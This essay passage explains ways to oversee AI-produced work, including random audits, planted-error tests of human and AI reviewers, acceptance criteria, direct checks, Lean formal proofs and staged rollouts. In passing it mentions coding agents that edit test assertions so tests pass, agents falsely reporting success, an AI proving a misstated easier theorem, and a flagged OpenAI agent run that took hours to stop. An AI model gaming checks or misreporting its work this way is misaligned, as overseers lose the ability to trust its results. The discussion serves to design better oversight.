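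An auditor can still give risky work more attention. Suppose a company audits 20% of its 1,000 high-risk changes and finds six bad ones, then audits 2% of its 10,000 low-risk changes and finds one. Dividing each count by the share audited gives estimates of 30 bad changes in the high-risk group and 50 in the low-risk group. The second estimate is very rough because it rests on one finding, but without those 200 low-risk audits the company wouldn't know that most of its bad changes might be in the low-risk group.

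### Measuring what human review adds

An audit estimates how many bad changes AI accepts, but not how many a human reviewer would have stopped. To measure that, a company could run the randomised test suggested for RADAR, sending some AI-accepted low-risk changes to a human reviewer and merging the rest as usual. Auditors who don't know which changes had a reviewer would later look for faults in both groups. The company would have to compare the groups as originally assigned, even if some reviewers skipped their changes, because otherwise people's choices would distort the comparison, as in Vercel's trial.

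Let p₁ be the share of bad changes without human review and p₂ the share with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If review cuts the share from 1% to 0.5%, the test needs about 4,700 changes per group. Meta has more than enough changes, though carefully auditing 9,400 of them would take thousands of hours. If the shares were 5% and 2.5%, about 900 per group would be enough. The result would apply only to reviewers with a workload similar to that of the reviewers tested, so a company that tested fresh, attentive reviewers couldn't assume that hurried ones add as much.

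### Testing the checkers with planted errors

Airport security has a similar problem, because weapons are extremely rare in the X-ray images screeners check, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Most airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, explain that the inserted images make threats less rare, give screeners immediate feedback and record how many they miss. At the large European airport in their study, screeners missed about 12% of the inserted threats. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales cite a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

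Planted errors can also show when people tire. The Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) cites a study in which screeners with a high workload became worse at detecting inserted threats after ten minutes. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. A software company could plant faults to find out how many changes a programmer can review before catching fewer of them.

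The test works only if the planted errors look real. About one in six of the inserted threats at the European airport looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 screeners examine such images and estimated that excluding the badly aligned ones would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. That is a small distortion, but planted code might be easier to spot, perhaps because of an unfamiliar style.

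Results for one person are also uncertain. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 58% to 92%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling data until the sample is large enough, and using a large set of threats that represents what screeners need to find.

With enough data, a company can estimate how many real faults its reviewers miss. Suppose they catch 30 of 50 planted faults, or 60%, and find 12 real faults in the same work. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the work contained about 20 real faults, and the reviewers missed about eight.

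### Planted errors in AI-made work

Researchers already test AI reviewers this way. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, planted 65 defects in scientific software that AI agents extend. Automatic checks stopped 18 of them. An AI reviewer from a different company than the code-writing model then rejected 46 of the remaining 47, but it also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 changes that reached this reviewer were defective, it would reject about 49 defective changes and 551 others, so only about 8% of the changes it rejected would be defective.

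Without the 69 sound changes, a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed perfect. Most of the AI reviewer's rejections of sound changes named real weaknesses, usually in the tests. Its near-perfect catch rate somewhat overstates its ability, because Zhou took 11 of the planted errors from faults the reviewer had objected to in earlier work. Other models caught as few as 31 of the 47 defects, and some rejected far fewer sound changes.

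It is difficult to plant errors that properly test a reviewer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes inserting 100 errors into experimental psychology papers. The first set was so basic that AI models solved the test immediately. To make the errors harder to find, the test's creators had to delete important information as well as insert mistakes. A test for reviewers of the billing program should do the same, for instance by removing a rule about the installation fee from the written request.

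Companies have done much less to test the people who review AI's work. Pistillo and colleagues write that Apollo has planted failures in records of agents' work to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who see what those monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo has an interest in recommending such tests because it carries them out, but the precedents it cites are sound. Besides airport screening, they include US clinical laboratories, which must analyse samples whose correct results are withheld from them alongside those of real patients.

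Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is probably the closest published test of people, though it used neither a company's own reviewers nor finished work. A test that used both would take some of the reviewers' time, and the company would need a reliable way to remove the planted faults before release.

### Criteria written before the work begins

People can also do part of the judging before the AI starts. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, gives a sample instruction for a coding agent to implement only the stated acceptance criteria, leave billing and the existing tests' assertions alone, and stop if it can't run a required check. An assertion is the part of a test that states the expected result, so an agent that can edit assertions can make a test pass without doing what the test was meant to check.

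In the billing example, a colleague from sales might write before the work begins that an invoice with a $1,000 subscription and a $200 installation fee must come to $1,100. The agent's program takes 10% off everything and produces $1,080, so the test fails without anybody reading the code. If the manager had written the criterion, the expected total would probably have been $1,080. This protection depends on involving a second person who knows the contracts, and somebody has to find that person in advance.

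Passi and Singh describe a debate about how much scientists in the biology laboratory should specify when they give an agent a task. They could provide just the goal and the data, which leaves the choice of method to the agent. Explaining the intermediate steps as well takes experts' time, and they may end up doing so much of the reasoning that little is left to delegate. For acceptance, examples of correct results are often enough, but the agent that used one fly to represent the group shows that scientists sometimes have to specify the method too.

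Strict checks also slow the work down. In Osmani's sample system, one feature that passed without a rejection took 7 minutes, while another that was rejected twice and needed a human decision took 56 minutes. The features were different, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

### Checks against the world

A check of the result itself is more useful than one that relies on the agent's report. Expecting such a check may also keep agents honest, which is one possible reason there were few false successes in the simulated telecom tasks.

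*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents built the platform, and other agents reviewed their work. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but none established that a usable backup existed. A direct check would restore the backup to a test machine and open some of the records.

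Checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. One of the platform's audits stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If two of ten checks never ran and the other eight passed, such a report would show a 100% pass rate. A team can prevent this by listing the checks it expects and counting a missing result as a failure.

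The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She checked a test by having the failure it was meant to detect recreated and confirming that the test then failed. This applies the planted-error method to software instead of people. Ferris and Bonilla studied only one platform, and they don't claim that its methods reduced the number of defects.

### A proof that nobody has to read

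Mathematics offers the strongest case for accepting work that people haven't read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software does this checking, so nobody needs to follow the 17 million lines.

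In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, Lean's users certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement. The community put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
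4. The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it.

Software can handle the last three, but people have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. They could do so without relying on the producer, because the statement was an acceptance criterion that somebody else had set in advance. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. More than a year before the proof, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that wrote it.

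Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, shows how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that uses them without excluding zero looks right and compiles, but is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because an AI could prove the easier version and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

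Sometimes the statement itself is a lot to read. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked all the complicated ones. About 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could have assumed that the code stated the main theorem.

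The checking software can have faults too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes using a bug in Lean to make a nonsensical proof appear correct. The version of Lean used for the Riemann hypothesis proof had this bug, but the trick also needed an extra assumption that Lean's compiler is correct. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard assumptions, which rules out that trick.

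For most other work, nobody has a vetted statement of what people want. A programmer could formally prove that the billing program takes 10% off every annual invoice. The proof would be valid, but the program would still discount installation fees that the company meant to charge in full.

### Undoing a bad acceptance

If a company can undo mistakes easily, it can accept more work without a person checking it first. Suppose a company releases changes in stages, as the Claude Code team does, and gives a change to 1% of its 100,000 customers first. A fault that affects one customer in 500 has an 86% chance of affecting at least one of those first 1,000. If the company notices the fault and stops the release there, the fault reaches about two customers instead of 200. A fault that affects one customer in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first group.

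Somebody also has to notice the fault. The billing mistake gives customers an extra discount, so they have little reason to complain, and the change could pass through every stage. A delay before merging, such as the one Meta imposes on bots' changes, helps only if somebody looks at the change during that time.

People may stop an agent too late even when they start reviewing a flag quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A surge of flags could cause much longer delays. At the 50 reviews a week reported for Anthropic, clearing 5,000 flags would take almost two years, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

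Automatic repair is faster but can also cause damage. On the healthcare platform, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the business. Ferris and Bonilla therefore recommend limiting what a check can do when it may be wrong.

Removing a faulty change also doesn't undo its effects. Zhou's system adds each new tool as a single unit, so a scientist can withdraw it in one step, but any published result that relied on the tool still needs correcting. Some of an agent's actions can't be reversed at all, such as publishing customer records or deleting the only copy of a file.

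A person has to decide on such acts before they happen. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting large training runs or deploying a model internally. They also propose planting flawed proposals among the AI's requests to see how many the approvers reject. The list of reserved decisions has to be short enough for approvers to study each request, or they will approve out of habit, as people do with permission prompts.

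### What an overseer needs

Most of these methods depend on people who can understand what an AI did and respond to it. Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components:

- Knowledge: users understand what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: they can see and interpret its actions, including the intermediate steps.
- Control: they can limit its tools, its access to data and what it may do.
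- Intervention: they can stop or correct it in time.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, since a pause button is little help to a user who can't tell what the agent has done. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders gave more attention to intervention, and sometimes control, than to knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh suggest this is partly because an approval prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

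They consider auditing, monitoring and steering all necessary, but object to relying on users to do them without help. Auditing can take far longer than the task seems to justify. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. Asking an agent to explain itself is a poor shortcut, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

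People who monitor an agent while it works must handle the same large amount of information under time pressure. Passi and Singh recommend showing users a few important cues instead of everything. A researcher in the biology laboratory, for example, plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something is wrong with the data. But when an agent moves data between two programming languages, it can shift every label by one video frame because one language counts from zero and the other from one, and the plot will still look plausible.

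Steering means setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts. It can prevent known mistakes, but it requires users to anticipate how the agent will fail. The manager in the billing example couldn't have listed an exception they had forgotten.

Passi and Singh warn that users of such agents can end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. They want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want organisations that use agents to give overseers time, training, access to records and the authority to stop an agent or make it redo the work. A company that pays trained staff to audit a random sample would be following much of this advice.

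Their evidence consists mainly of cases, many from one laboratory that was testing agents on repeatable tasks. It shows how oversight can fail, but not how often, or how much the proposed features would help. A company could measure how much a feature helps by planting similar faults before and after adding it and comparing how many its reviewers catch.
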